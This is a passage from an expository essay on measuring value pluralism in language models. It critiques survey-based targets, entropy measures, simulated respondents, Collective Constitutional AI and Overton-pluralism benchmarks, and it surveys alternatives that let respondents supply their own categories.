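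If the assumption holds, a standard result called the data-processing inequality applies. According to *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017), it means that transforming data can only reduce our ability to tell two distributions apart. For the Jensen-Shannon distance,

$$D_{JS}(P_A, P_B) \le D_{JS}(\pi_A, \pi_B),$$

so two groups' answers can't be further apart than their positions. The same is true of the total variation distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

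Suppose that in each of two groups, 60 percent choose "environment" over "growth". In group A, everyone who chooses environment does so because they worry about their children's health. In group B, everyone who chooses it does so because they believe that the land belongs to their ancestors. The people who choose growth have the same reason in both groups.

| | Environment, for health | Environment, for the ancestors | Growth |
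|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Group B | 0% | 60% | 40% |

On the survey item, both groups are (0.6, 0.4), so their similarity is 1. On the finer list, they are (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0, 0.6, 0.4), with the midpoint (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Group A's departure from the midpoint is

$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.4 \log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.4} = 0.6,$$

and group B's is the same. The distance is $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$, and the similarity is about 0.23. Merging the first two columns removes the entire difference because group A's surplus in one column exactly fills its deficit in the other.

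If the people who choose growth also had entirely different reasons in the two groups, the similarity of the two groups' positions would be 0. Two groups can therefore match perfectly on the item however much their positions differ.

A low similarity score between two groups' answers can show that the groups differ. If the score is 0.7, their positions are at least 0.3 apart, provided that the item works the same way in both groups. A high score can't show that the groups are alike, though it is what researchers aim for when they train a model to match a population.

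### When the rule differs between groups

Now suppose two groups have identical positions. In each, 60 percent want to protect the land for their ancestors' sake and 40 percent want jobs. In group A, everyone in the first camp chooses "environment". In group B, the translated word reminds people of nature reserves that evicted villagers, so half of the first camp chooses "growth" instead. The shares choosing "environment" and "growth" are (0.6, 0.4) in group A and (0.3, 0.7) in group B, with a similarity of 0.74.

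The distance between the answers is 0.26, although the distance between the positions is zero. This doesn't contradict the inequality, which applies when both distributions go through the same transformation (*On Data-Processing and Majorization Inequalities for f-Divergences with Applications*, 2019). Here, each group has its own transformation. If the transformation can differ between groups, even a low score doesn't prove that the groups' positions differ.

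Two such errors can also cancel out. If 80 percent of group B wanted to protect the land but a quarter of them avoided the unpopular word, 60 percent would choose "environment", and the two groups would appear to match exactly.

### The finer list is also somebody's list

The figure of 0.77 depends on a list of three positions made up for the example. Someone else might split the worry about health into fear of dirty water and fear of dust, or treat concern for children and respect for ancestors as one kind of duty to family. The second change would make the two groups identical again.

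Splitting positions more finely never reduces the distance between two groups. If the list were so detailed that no two people held the same position, every pair of groups would be at distance 1, including two random halves of the same village. Surveys therefore can't approximate a true distance between groups, because none exists, and a list can only be fine enough for a particular purpose.

Listing people's moral reasons involves many choices. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected comments from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model trained to identify values found 3,783 different expressions of values in the comments and in AI models' answers to the same dilemmas. Software grouped these into 73 clusters, another model named the clusters, and five people revised these into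 a list of 60 values.

The clusters were not clearly separate. The best grouping had a silhouette score of only 0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1 where values close to 1 mean the clusters are far apart. Four of the five people agreed on the final list, so it wasn't arbitrary, but the data alone would not have produced it.

### What entropy and variance count

Researchers often measure the plurality of a set of answers by its entropy,

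$$H(o) = -\sum_o P(o) \log_2 P(o),$$

which Liu and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Another measure is the variance of the answers. Both describe how widely people spread over the options, so they can only register disagreement that the options express.

Suppose a mine is proposed in each of two regions, and a survey asks residents to choose "environment" or "jobs." Everyone in the north sees the mine as a choice between the two, and they split evenly. The south has two communities of equal size. One asks whether the ancestors would permit the mine, and the other asks whether the water would stay safe to drink. Everyone in both communities concludes that the mine should not open and chooses "environment." The entropy of the answers is 1 bit in the north and 0 in the south. If we score the options as 0 and 1, the variance is 0.25 in the north, the highest possible, and 0 in the south,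 so the south has no plurality by either measure.

If each position leads to one answer, the entropy of positions has two parts:

$$H(\theta) = H(o) + H(\theta \mid o).$$

The last term is the variety of positions among people who gave the same answer. Both regions contain two equally common positions, so $H(\theta)$ is 1 in each. The answers reflect all of this variety in the north but none of it in the south, where it is all in the last term, which the survey doesn't measure. Even $H(\theta)$ doesn't distinguish the northerners' disagreement about the answer to a shared question from the southerners' asking different questions.

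Which of two populations counts as more plural can also depend on whether spread is measured by entropy or variance. If people spread evenly over a four-point scale, the normalised entropy is 1. If half choose one end and half the other, it falls to 0.5. But with answers scored from 0 to 1 in equal steps, the variance rises from 0.14 for the even spread to 0.25 for the split between the ends.

Russo and colleagues measured the entropy of reasons as well as verdicts. They collected 51,776 judgments from human commenters on 1,618 dilemmas, each consisting of a verdict (acceptable or unacceptable) and a written explanation, and asked ten models for the same number of judgments. The models came close to the human verdicts when nearly all the commenters agreed, but not when opinion was divided. On the most evenly split dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from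 the human share by about 34 percentage points.

The models gave a narrower range of reasons than people did, even where their verdicts matched. The average normalised entropy of the values mentioned in each dilemma was 0.57 for people and 0.46 for models, and it was higher for people at every level of agreement. Over all the dilemmas, the ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions but 35.2 percent of people's. Part of the gap may come from vocabulary, because thousands of commenters phrase things in more ways than ten models do. Still, on the dilemmas where people agreed, the models would have scored well on a test that recorded only verdicts, and that test would not have measured the difference in reasons.

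### Better answers to each question, but not the right pattern

People's answers to different questions are related, and a score that treats each question separately ignores these relationships. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that better match the answers to individual questions also reproduce the relationships between them.

The researchers used 193 items from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. They steered Phi-3-mini, a small language model, in two ways. One was persona prompting, in which the model is instructed to answer as a member of the group. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of fine-tuned versions of the model, each trained on posts from a Reddit forum for one group, such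 as AskAGerman. Each version answered every question 500 times.

The researchers first compared the marginal distributions. They measured error by the Wasserstein distance, as a fraction of the scale, for questions with ordered options, and by the total variation distance for the rest. The average error was 0.198 for fine-tuning and 0.219 for persona prompting. Fine-tuning improved on the unsteered model for all ten groups and on persona prompting for eight.

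To compare the patterns, they calculated each group's average answer to the 175 items with ordered options, then correlated every pair of items across the ten groups. For example, if groups that attach more importance to religion also tend to be stricter about divorce, those two items correlate positively. The item pairs give 15,225 correlations for people and the same number for each kind of steering. The table shows how closely the models' correlations followed the human ones.

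| | Agreement with the human pattern | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 |
| Human averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 |
| One half of the human sample against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The agreement column is itself a correlation, so 1 would be a perfect match. Persona prompting scored slightly higher than fine-tuning, although it matched the individual items less well. It was better at reproducing which items go together, but its typical error was larger, so it was worse at reproducing how strongly they do. Combining the items into 12 topics raised agreement to 0.240 for persona prompting and lowered it to −0.018 for fine-tuning. Both results are very poor by human standards.

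The study is weaker evidence about the limits of marginal distributions than it may seem. Its correlations are calculated from each group's average answers, which come from the group's marginal distributions. A model that matched every group perfectly on every item would therefore also match all 15,225 correlations. Williams and colleagues found that a modest average error on the items can still badly distort how groups differ. They did not test whether a model could match every item and still combine the answers wrongly within individual people. They note that such a test would require simulating whole respondents, with each answer depending on the earlier ones.

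They also acknowledge testing only one small model, and only in English. The model had a strong bias towards options late in the list, and reversing the order shifted its average answer by about a fifth of the scale. They reversed the order in half the runs to cancel out the bias, which corrects the average but increases the spread. Mixing two equal halves whose averages differ by $d$ adds $d^2/4$ to the variance, which is about 0.01 here. The total variance for persona prompting was 0.075, so perhaps a seventh of what looked like diversity of opinion came from the order of the options.

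### The same percentages from different people

Bang, Kim and Min (2026) provide the missing test in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American surveys and had the models answer for each person. They could then correlate the answers of individual simulated people.

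The simulated people were much more consistent than real people. Their opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and medical care for veterans, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated, and party affiliation explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers. GPT-6.1-Sol, the only commercial model, gave the most extreme results, but it answered all the questions at once while the others answered them separately.

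Bang and colleagues then adjusted the answers so that the overall share for each option matched the human share. On one survey, the correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.54 times the human level for one model and 2.43 times for another. A simulated population can therefore match the human share for every option and still link opinions on unrelated issues more strongly than people do.

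Making the answers more random, for example by raising the temperature, reduces these correlations but creates another problem. The variance of the answers to an item is the sum of two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_r\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid r]\big)}_{\text{between people}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_r\big[\operatorname{Var}(x \mid r)\big]}_{\text{within a person}}.$$

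In one town, half the people always answer yes and half always answer no. In another, everyone tosses a coin to decide each answer. Both towns split evenly, with the same entropy and variance, but only the first has a lasting disagreement. Bang and colleagues use "reliability" to mean the share of the variance that is between people, which is 1 in the first town and 0 in the second.

In one of their surveys, most respondents answered the same questions again after ten days, which gave a human baseline for reliability. When the researchers adjusted Qwen, one of the open models, by the usual methods (a higher temperature, invented life stories or instructions to be diverse), its reliability was only 33 to 59 percent of the human level. These methods produced a realistic spread partly by giving the same simulated person different opinions on different occasions.

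Their own method instead gives each simulated person a stable level of political engagement, a set of values and some specific disagreements with their party. With this method, Qwen reached 95 percent of human reliability on the same survey, and its correlations between unrelated issues were 1.10 times the human level. Its overall pattern of correlations still had a larger error than a second sample of real people would have.

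### What more survey data would recover

Researchers could fix some of these losses by putting the closed questions they write to more people, asking them more often or recording the answers in more detail, but other losses would remain.

| What is missing from the national shares | Would more data of the same kind recover it? |
|---|---|
| How answers go together within a person | Yes, by keeping each respondent's answers linked |
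| Differences between subgroups | Yes, with larger samples |
| How strongly people feel | Mostly, with graded options or follow-up items |
| How stable an opinion is | Yes, by interviewing people again |
| Reasons for an answer | Only those that the questionnaire lists |
| Categories that no option expresses | No |
| Which questions matter to people | Only among the questions on offer |

Linked answers are the easiest to recover, because the original surveys already contain them. In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026), one model learns how often people choose each answer and another learns to complete whole questionnaires. A program then selects completed questionnaires so that the overall share of each answer matches the first model's predictions. It never changes individual answers, which preserves the relationships between answers within each questionnaire.

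Huang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning on separate questions, using 1,000 respondents to a European survey of values. Both methods had an error of 0.054 on individual items. On combinations of answers to related questions, the error was 0.042 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.022 for their method. So a fairly small linked sample can recover much of this structure.

But a model can reproduce these correlations without understanding anybody's outlook. *Plausible but Not Valid* includes a comparison with a Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that generates artificial respondents with the same answer shares and correlations as the human data. It uses no language model and no information about what the questions mean.

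Measuring a subgroup's opinions accurately is mainly a matter of cost. In a sample of 1,000, a minority of 5 percent has about 50 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing this to three points would take about 21,000 interviews, unless the survey sampled the minority at a higher rate.

The differences can be large enough to justify this. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave value questionnaires to more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On one questionnaire, the average gap between demographic groups within a country was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between countries.

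Strength of feeling is harder to measure because people use rating scales differently. But a follow-up question about how much the issue matters to them would at least separate someone with a slight preference for the environment from someone who would block the road to the mine.

### What it would not recover

Reasons are a borderline case. In the invented example, a follow-up item with options for health and for the ancestors would separate the two groups. But the pollster would already have to know about both reasons to write it, as with an item about angry mountains.

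Yao and colleagues asked people to rank the values behind their answers. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies to be responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean's main concern was whether information was accurate and verifiable, while the Chinese participant's was social harm and public order. This suggests what a yes-or-no item would leave out, since the two might disagree about a report that was accurate but likely to cause a panic. The researchers selected this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how common such cases are.

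Asking more questions about general values may not reveal much about people's reasons either. Yao and colleagues tested whether a person's answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values that person would rank higher in a concrete situation. The predictions were right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The test may have somewhat understated the questionnaire's accuracy, because a language model had to translate the values people named into the questionnaire's ten categories.

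The ranking also changed with the subject. Participants gave more weight to conformity than to self-direction in questions about law and rights, but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity in questions about personal life choices.

Missing categories are harder to detect, because people such as the Andean villager can still choose an option that doesn't fit their view. Fixed questions also make it hard to learn which questions matter to people. Yao and colleagues let participants choose the situations that they thought revealed most about their culture's values. Family, education, work and personal choices were popular in all four countries, but Singaporeans chose religion and politics each about two percentage points more often than average. These differences are small, and the procedure probably limited them, because participants could choose only from situations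 that the researchers had taken from existing datasets and filtered with GPT-5.2. To learn what people would raise themselves, researchers have to ask without supplying a list. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026) uses data collected this way in a survey of 5,629 people in 13 countries.

### Whether a partial summary is good enough

In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026), Branco, Silva and colleagues conclude that survey statistics are the wrong way to measure culture. In a section called "Going astray with statistics from surveys", they criticise earlier work that compared models with survey respondents grouped by gender, education, class and age. They object that what a group regards as its culture usually has little to do with such divisions. For example, people enjoy fado, a kind of Portuguese song, whatever their education.

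The example shows a weakness in measuring plurality by spread. If nearly everyone in Portugal likes fado, answers to a question about it have almost no entropy there, so the things people share most widely contribute least to the measure. This is a weaker objection to surveys in general, because a question about fado would probably show a clear difference between Portugal and Poland. But international questionnaires rarely include such questions, since they ask about subjects that apply everywhere.

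Branco and colleagues also argue that the survey approach implies that one model can handle at most one culture. That is true of a model that must match a single set of percentages without knowing who is asking, but it doesn't follow for a model that receives the country in its prompt. Their own results show how much this context can matter. They wrote 327 factual questions about Portugal without naming the country, such as who was the first king. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36 percent correctly, but 78 percent when instructed to assume a Portuguese context.

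The Portuguese test can't replace opinion surveys, because each of its questions must have one correct answer that anyone educated in Portugal would know. Its guidelines explicitly rule out asking who is right about legalising abortion, which is the kind of question distributional pluralism is for.

The more general reply to the critics is that any summary leaves things out, and that the omissions matter only for some purposes. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) takes this view of value surveys, calling them useful but "partial windows" on culture. A government that wants to predict a referendum on the mine needs to know that 60 percent oppose it, and their reasons make no difference to the count.

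Statisticians call a summary sufficient when it loses nothing relevant to the question. *Information Measures* (2014) explains that the data-processing inequality then becomes an equality. When comparing two groups, a survey item is sufficient if the people who chose each option have the same mix of positions in both groups. Suppose that in each group, a third of those who chose "environment" did so for health and two thirds for the ancestors, and that the mix of reasons also matched for every other option. The item would then capture the whole difference between the groups without recording anyone's reasons.

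In our opening example, the survey item is not sufficient, and it would mislead anyone who wanted to negotiate. If the mining company offered to build a water treatment plant, many opponents in group A might change their minds, but those in group B would have no reason to. A chatbot could match both groups' percentages perfectly and still give group B the arguments of group A. Researchers couldn't tell from the percentages whether this was happening, so they would have to ask at least some of the people who chose "environment" what they meant by it.

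## Methods that let respondents supply the categories

In the 1980s, Michael Bond, a psychologist working in Hong Kong, wanted to know what a survey of values would find if Chinese scholars chose the items. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede had published a large comparison of national values in 1980, based on a survey of IBM employees. He placed countries on four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (the weight people give to achievement over caring for others) and uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with the unpredictable). In an account published by IACCP (2019), an association of cross-cultural psychologists, Hofstede recalls that Bond suspected Western researchers' similar ways of thinking influenced such research, and designed a survey to test this.

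### A questionnaire with Chinese items

Bond and his colleagues published their study in 1987 under the collective name Chinese Culture Connection. Chinese scholars named values they considered fundamental, and the researchers turned these into 40 items, including thrift, filial piety and a sense of shame. University students in 22 countries rated how important each value was to them. The researchers averaged the ratings within each country and looked for groups of items whose averages rose and fell together across countries. Each group formed a dimension.

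They found four dimensions, three of which correlated strongly with Hofstede's power distance, individualism and masculinity. They called the fourth Confucian work dynamism. Countries scored high on it if their students valued persistence and thrift above respect for tradition and saving face. It was unrelated to any of Hofstede's dimensions, but its correlation with economic growth from 1965 to 1984 was 0.70.

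With 22 countries, that correlation has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.40 to 0.87. The students also gave their ratings after the growth had happened, so growth may have shaped the values. The dimensions are uncertain too, because the researchers had more items than countries. When Montag, Ko and Sindermann (2022) tested the questionnaire on German, English and Taiwanese/Chinese samples, their best version had only 29 items and two factors, and they called it "still not optimal". But they were studying differences between individuals, which need not follow the same pattern as differences between countries.

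The comparison showed that Hofstede's questionnaire had missed Confucian work dynamism and that Bond's had no equivalent of uncertainty avoidance. Hofstede later adopted the new dimension as his fifth and called it long-term orientation. He and Michael Minkov then measured something similar using existing World Values Survey items, such as those on thrift and national pride. So a category that one group of researchers missed can sometimes become part of a shared questionnaire after someone else points it out.

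The Chinese Culture Connection only changed who wrote the list. All the students still rated the same 40 items, so those outside China judged values chosen by Chinese scholars, much as Chinese respondents answer Western questions. The scholars also chose on behalf of other Chinese people, many of whom might have named different values.

### Statements that participants write themselves

Polis, an online platform for public consultation, lets participants write the items while the survey is running. They vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements by other participants and can add their own. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used it to collect principles for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they turned the results into a constitution, the list of principles used in Constitutional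 AI.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They also wrote 21 seed statements as examples, because pilot participants who saw none were often confused about what to propose. Seven of these were based on Anthropic's existing constitution. In the main study, people had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own.

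The participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, but only 275 remained after moderation. The researchers removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, though they reworded some instead where they could. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. People could therefore raise new subjects, but only if the researchers understood the statement and thought they could train the model to follow it.

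To find groups of people with similar opinions, the researchers used a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. A technique called principal component analysis found the two directions in which people's votes differed most, which gave every participant a position on a flat map. A clustering procedure then grouped people who were close together. It produced two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than the stated number of participants.)

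The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which for a statement $s$ is

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

This score multiplies the estimated chances that a random member of each group agrees with the statement. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other agree, the result is 0.72. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. A statement with equal support in both groups needed about 85 percent agreement in each to reach the cut-off. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

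*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule. The formula gives a large minority some protection, because the bigger group can't pass a statement that the smaller one rejects. But it protects only people whose votes are distinctive and numerous enough to form a group.

Huang and her colleagues' results bear on whether the public wants a model that reflects its opinions, though their study did not ask this. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. But on OpinionQA, the public's model matched the survey answers of every American political group less closely, by 2 to 3 points. The researchers think this was because it more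 often declined to give an opinion, which fits the public's preference for impartial answers. If they are right, following people's wishes about a chatbot can make it worse at reproducing their opinions.

### What happens to an unfamiliar statement

Suppose a similar consultation in Peru asked for rules for a chatbot that gives advice about mines, and the Andean villager wrote, "The AI should ask whether the mountain has agreed." A moderator who took this for nonsense would remove it before anyone could vote on it.

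If the statement stayed, other people would have to make sense of it. Suppose the votes produced a mostly rural group and a mostly urban one. In the rural group 95 percent agree with the statement, but only 20 percent do in the urban group, where most of the rest pass because they don't know what it means. The group-aware consensus is $0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.19$. The formula doesn't distinguish people who reject a statement from people who don't understand it, because neither has agreed.

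Another participant writes, "The AI should ask whether local people have agreed." With 90 percent support in each group, the statement scores 0.81 and enters the constitution. The villager may welcome the rule, but under it the mountain's agreement no longer matters. Selecting for consensus favours statements that both groups can accept in the terms they already use.

This loss is easier to reverse than the loss from a fixed questionnaire because it happens late in the process. Huang and her colleagues published the anonymised public input, so other researchers can look for statements that divided people or puzzled them. Researchers could also keep all the statements and give each a weight in training, an alternative that Huang and her colleagues mention. The model would then have to handle conflicting principles, a problem they leave unsolved even for their own constitution.

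### Asking people whether an answer represents them

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later adapted Polis-style voting to test models for Overton pluralism, measured by how many of the reasonable views on a question a single reply includes. The 1,208 American participants each worked through three of 60 questions. For each question, they wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters, rated how well the replies of eight models represented it, and voted on at least ten views written by other people.

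The votes divide the participants into groups, and each group counts as one viewpoint. If $W(x)$ is the set of viewpoints on question $x$, a model's coverage is

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x) = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints in } W(x) \text{ that the reply represents}}{\text{number of viewpoints in } W(x)}.$$

A viewpoint counts as represented if the people who hold it give the reply an average rating of at least 4 on a five-point scale, where 4 means "mostly represented". On a question about gun control, the votes produced six viewpoints. A reply that represented two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33, even if two thirds of the participants held those two. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it, so this reply would score about 0.66.

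The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average over the 60 questions. Counting a viewpoint as represented if any of the eight replies represented it raised the score only to 0.687. The models all beat the 0.169 that a model would score by representing exactly one viewpoint per question. But on the weighted score, only DeepSeek V3 beat a hypothetical model that always represented just the largest group.

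These scores rest on small groups. Each question had about 60 participants, and the 0.169 implies that they typically formed about six groups. Since the largest group had 52 percent of the people on average, the others had around six members each. If ratings within a group had a standard deviation of one point, the average of six ratings would have a standard error of 0.4, so chance would decide many cases near the cut-off. The rule can also give odd results. A group with ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 1 counts as represented because they average 4, while a group with ratings of 4, 4, 4 and 3 does not. However, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the models' ranking was stable when they moved the cut-off.

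Letting people judge replies for themselves may also set a stricter standard than checking replies against a list. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models mentioned on average 86 percent of the relevant values in medical cases, but the researchers had fixed the values in advance and counted any mention. Medical cases are very different from political questions, but a patient whose concern got only half a sentence might not feel that the reply represented them.

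Every new model needs thousands of new ratings, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict them. Gemini received each participant's written view and their ratings of other models' replies to the same question. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 for averaging the participant's other ratings. The paper reports a correlation of 0.88 between the rankings based on human and predicted ratings. But the researchers replaced human ratings with predicted ones for only one model at a time, leaving the other seven as they were. If we rank all eight models by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, comes seventh in the human ranking and first in the predicted one. The automated version therefore seems much less reliable than the 0.88 correlation suggests.

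### Training for coverage

The reinforcement learning method of Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trains a model to include more viewpoints in each reply. During training, the model writes several replies to a prompt, a program gives each one a reward, and the training makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. The main part of the reward is

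$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{reference perspectives that the reply matches}}{\text{all reference perspectives for the prompt}}.$$

Another part rewards a reply for not repeating itself, and a small third part rewards the correct format. The program compares sentences by meaning and lets each sentence match only one reference, so a model can't earn the reward more than once for the same point.

This again relies on a fixed list. Fu and colleagues call the references human perspectives, but they come from a dataset in which a machine wrote perspectives on each situation and people reviewed them. The researchers removed near-duplicates and had a language model add more until each situation had at least five. If a prompt has five references and a reply makes five distinct points, three of which match, its coverage is 0.6. If one of the other two points expresses a view that many people hold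 but the list lacks, it adds no more to coverage than an irrelevant remark would.

Within these limits, the training worked well. An automatic test scored replies to 2,000 new prompts out of 100 on how fully they expressed the reference perspectives. A small Qwen model averaged 27.2 before training, when explicitly asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without being asked. The trained model also did well on the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, so it probably learned more than the habits of one dataset. It could still learn to leave out views that its references leave out.

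### How coding restores a fixed list

Researchers could also let people or models answer freely and sort the answers afterwards, which survey researchers call coding. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), for example, a language model sorted free-text replies into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", with "other" covering replies that were unrelated to the question or did not answer it. If someone replied that jobs against the environment was the wrong question to ask, the model would most likely group this with the irrelevant replies. The reply would still be in the data, but the percentages would not show the objection.

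More detailed codes would help, but they make it harder for coders to agree. For *SparkMe* (2026), a system that interviews people, three human raters scored how fully 100 sets of interview notes covered a list of known facts, using a five-point scale. All three gave the same score in 39 percent of cases, which is far better than chance but would be a poor basis for an exact target distribution. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that leading models also make errors, overestimating how many distinct opinions a set of arguments contains and misreading passages in which a writer concedes a point to the other side.

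Researchers can also draw open-ended answers from existing discussions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues) compares models' open-ended replies with what people wrote to each other online. Participants in such discussions choose their own arguments and can dispute how a question is framed, which few surveys allow. But they chose to join in, so counting the comments that express a view does not show how much of the population holds it.

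### Narratives that respondents did not write

Descriptions of customs and situations might give a model some of the context that survey answers lack. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this for ten cultures, including Korean, Turkish and Brazilian. They fine-tuned a separate version of a model for each culture, either on World Values Survey data alone or on that data combined with texts from Wikipedia and NormAd, a collection of social norms with example situations.

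They then had each version judge whether texts from each of the ten cultures were offensive. If the training had captured real differences, the Korean version should have been the best judge of Korean texts, and so on. With $M_{j,i}$ for the accuracy of the version for culture $j$ on texts from culture $i$ (measured by the F1 score, which balances false alarms against missed cases), their measure of distinctiveness is

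$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}.$$

If the Korean version scores 36 on Korean texts and the Turkish version scores 40 on the same texts, the Korean term is 36/40, or 0.9. A perfect score of 1 means that no version did better on a culture's texts than that culture's own version. The table shows the results for the three models.

| Model | Survey alone | With Wikipedia | With NormAd | With both |
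|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone can make cultures look too similar and that narratives consistently help. The table supports this only for NormAd. Wikipedia lowered the score for two of the three models, and adding both sources never raised it. The measure is also seriously flawed, because if all ten versions behaved identically, each would tie for best on its own culture's texts and the score would be a perfect 1. A higher score can therefore mean that the versions have become more alike. For Llama, however, the rankings show a clearer advantage for the matching culture after the NormAd training, so that improvement may be real.

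Even if narratives help, these don't let respondents supply the categories. The researchers selected the Wikipedia articles, other people curated the norms, and the test offered only two answers, "offensive" and "not offensive". *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (2025) moves further from respondents by training models on conversations that language models produced by role-playing. A villager's own account of her dealings with the mountain would be a different kind of evidence, and researchers would have to collect it from her.

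### What each method preserves and costs

| Method | Who writes the categories | When answers become comparable | What it preserves | Cost and scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire from another culture | Scholars from that culture | Before anyone answers | Values that outside researchers miss | About the same as any survey, and easy to repeat in many countries |
| Statements with voting | Participants, after moderation | When people vote on each other's statements | Participants' subjects and much of their wording | Many votes and a good deal of editing by hand |
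| Open answers and narratives | Whoever writes the text | When someone codes the text or tests the model | Reasons and context, until the coding | Text is plentiful, but careful coding is slow |
| Overton measurement | Participants, in answer to a set question | When votes form groups and the groups rate replies | People's own judgment of whether a reply represents them | New ratings for each model, since the automated judge is unreliable |

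Fixed items are still the easiest to use across many countries. Voting on other people's statements requires a common language or a translation of every statement, and translators would have the same trouble with "democracy" or "religion" that survey organisations do. Both the constitution study and the Overton benchmark recruited only Americans, so they show that participants can usefully write and judge each other's statements within one country, but not that Peruvians and Egyptians could do so together.

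None of these methods directly produces a target distribution for a whole country either. Polis comes closest, since it records the share of people who agreed with each statement. But most participants vote on only a small fraction of the statements, and people who join late see statements that did not exist earlier. Researchers could put the most informative statements to a random sample afterwards. The statements would then be ordinary survey items, much like the values on Bond's list, except that participants would have written them.

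### Where survey targets are the better choice

If the task is to predict how people will answer a survey, the survey's own options are the right categories. A research organisation that wants to test a questionnaire on simulated respondents needs to know how many will choose "agree", including those who find the wording awkward. A model that replied with a thoughtful account of the mountain's wishes would not provide that number. The survey's own options are also the right categories for following a trend over several decades, because the wording has to stay the same.

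Surveys also reach people whom the more open methods tend to exclude. Writing a principle for an AI model takes confidence and some familiarity with the subject. The researchers screened people for the constitution study in a year when, according to a poll they cite, only 58 percent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. An interviewer with a fixed list can include someone who rarely writes, and a probability sample gives that person the same weight as a fluent writer. Bourdieu would reply that such people may be answering a different question from the one they were asked, but a consultation they never joined would not include their views at all.

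The case for survey targets is weaker when a chatbot gives advice or explains a dispute. Its users need an answer that reflects their concerns more than they need a country's percentages, and the chatbot doesn't have to use a pollster's options. The ratings in the Overton benchmark are noisy, but they are a closer measure of what these users need.

### Whether respondents can reject the question

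In all these methods, someone other than the respondents decides what to ask. In the Overton benchmark, 15 of the 60 questions came from a study of political bias in models. The other 45 came from an earlier project in which people around the world wrote their own prompts for chatbots, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues selected the ones that seemed subjective and well-formed, and the Americans who answered could not change the questions. The gun control question asked whether the government should impose stricter measures or protect broad gun rights. Participants could object to this choice in their written answers, and if enough people agreed, the objection might become a viewpoint of its own, but the next group of participants would still receive the same question.

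The constitution study was more open, because it asked only what principles a chatbot should follow. A participant could have written that a company should not be training such a chatbot, but the moderators would probably have removed the statement as irrelevant, since no model can act on it.

Te Kupenga is a survey of Māori wellbeing that New Zealand's statistics agency first ran in 2013. Māori advisers helped shape it, and it asks about areas of life that matter in Māori culture, including spirituality, customs, language and ties with kin. Respondents still choose from fixed answers and can't rewrite questions they dislike, but the survey doesn't start from questions that could be asked in every country.

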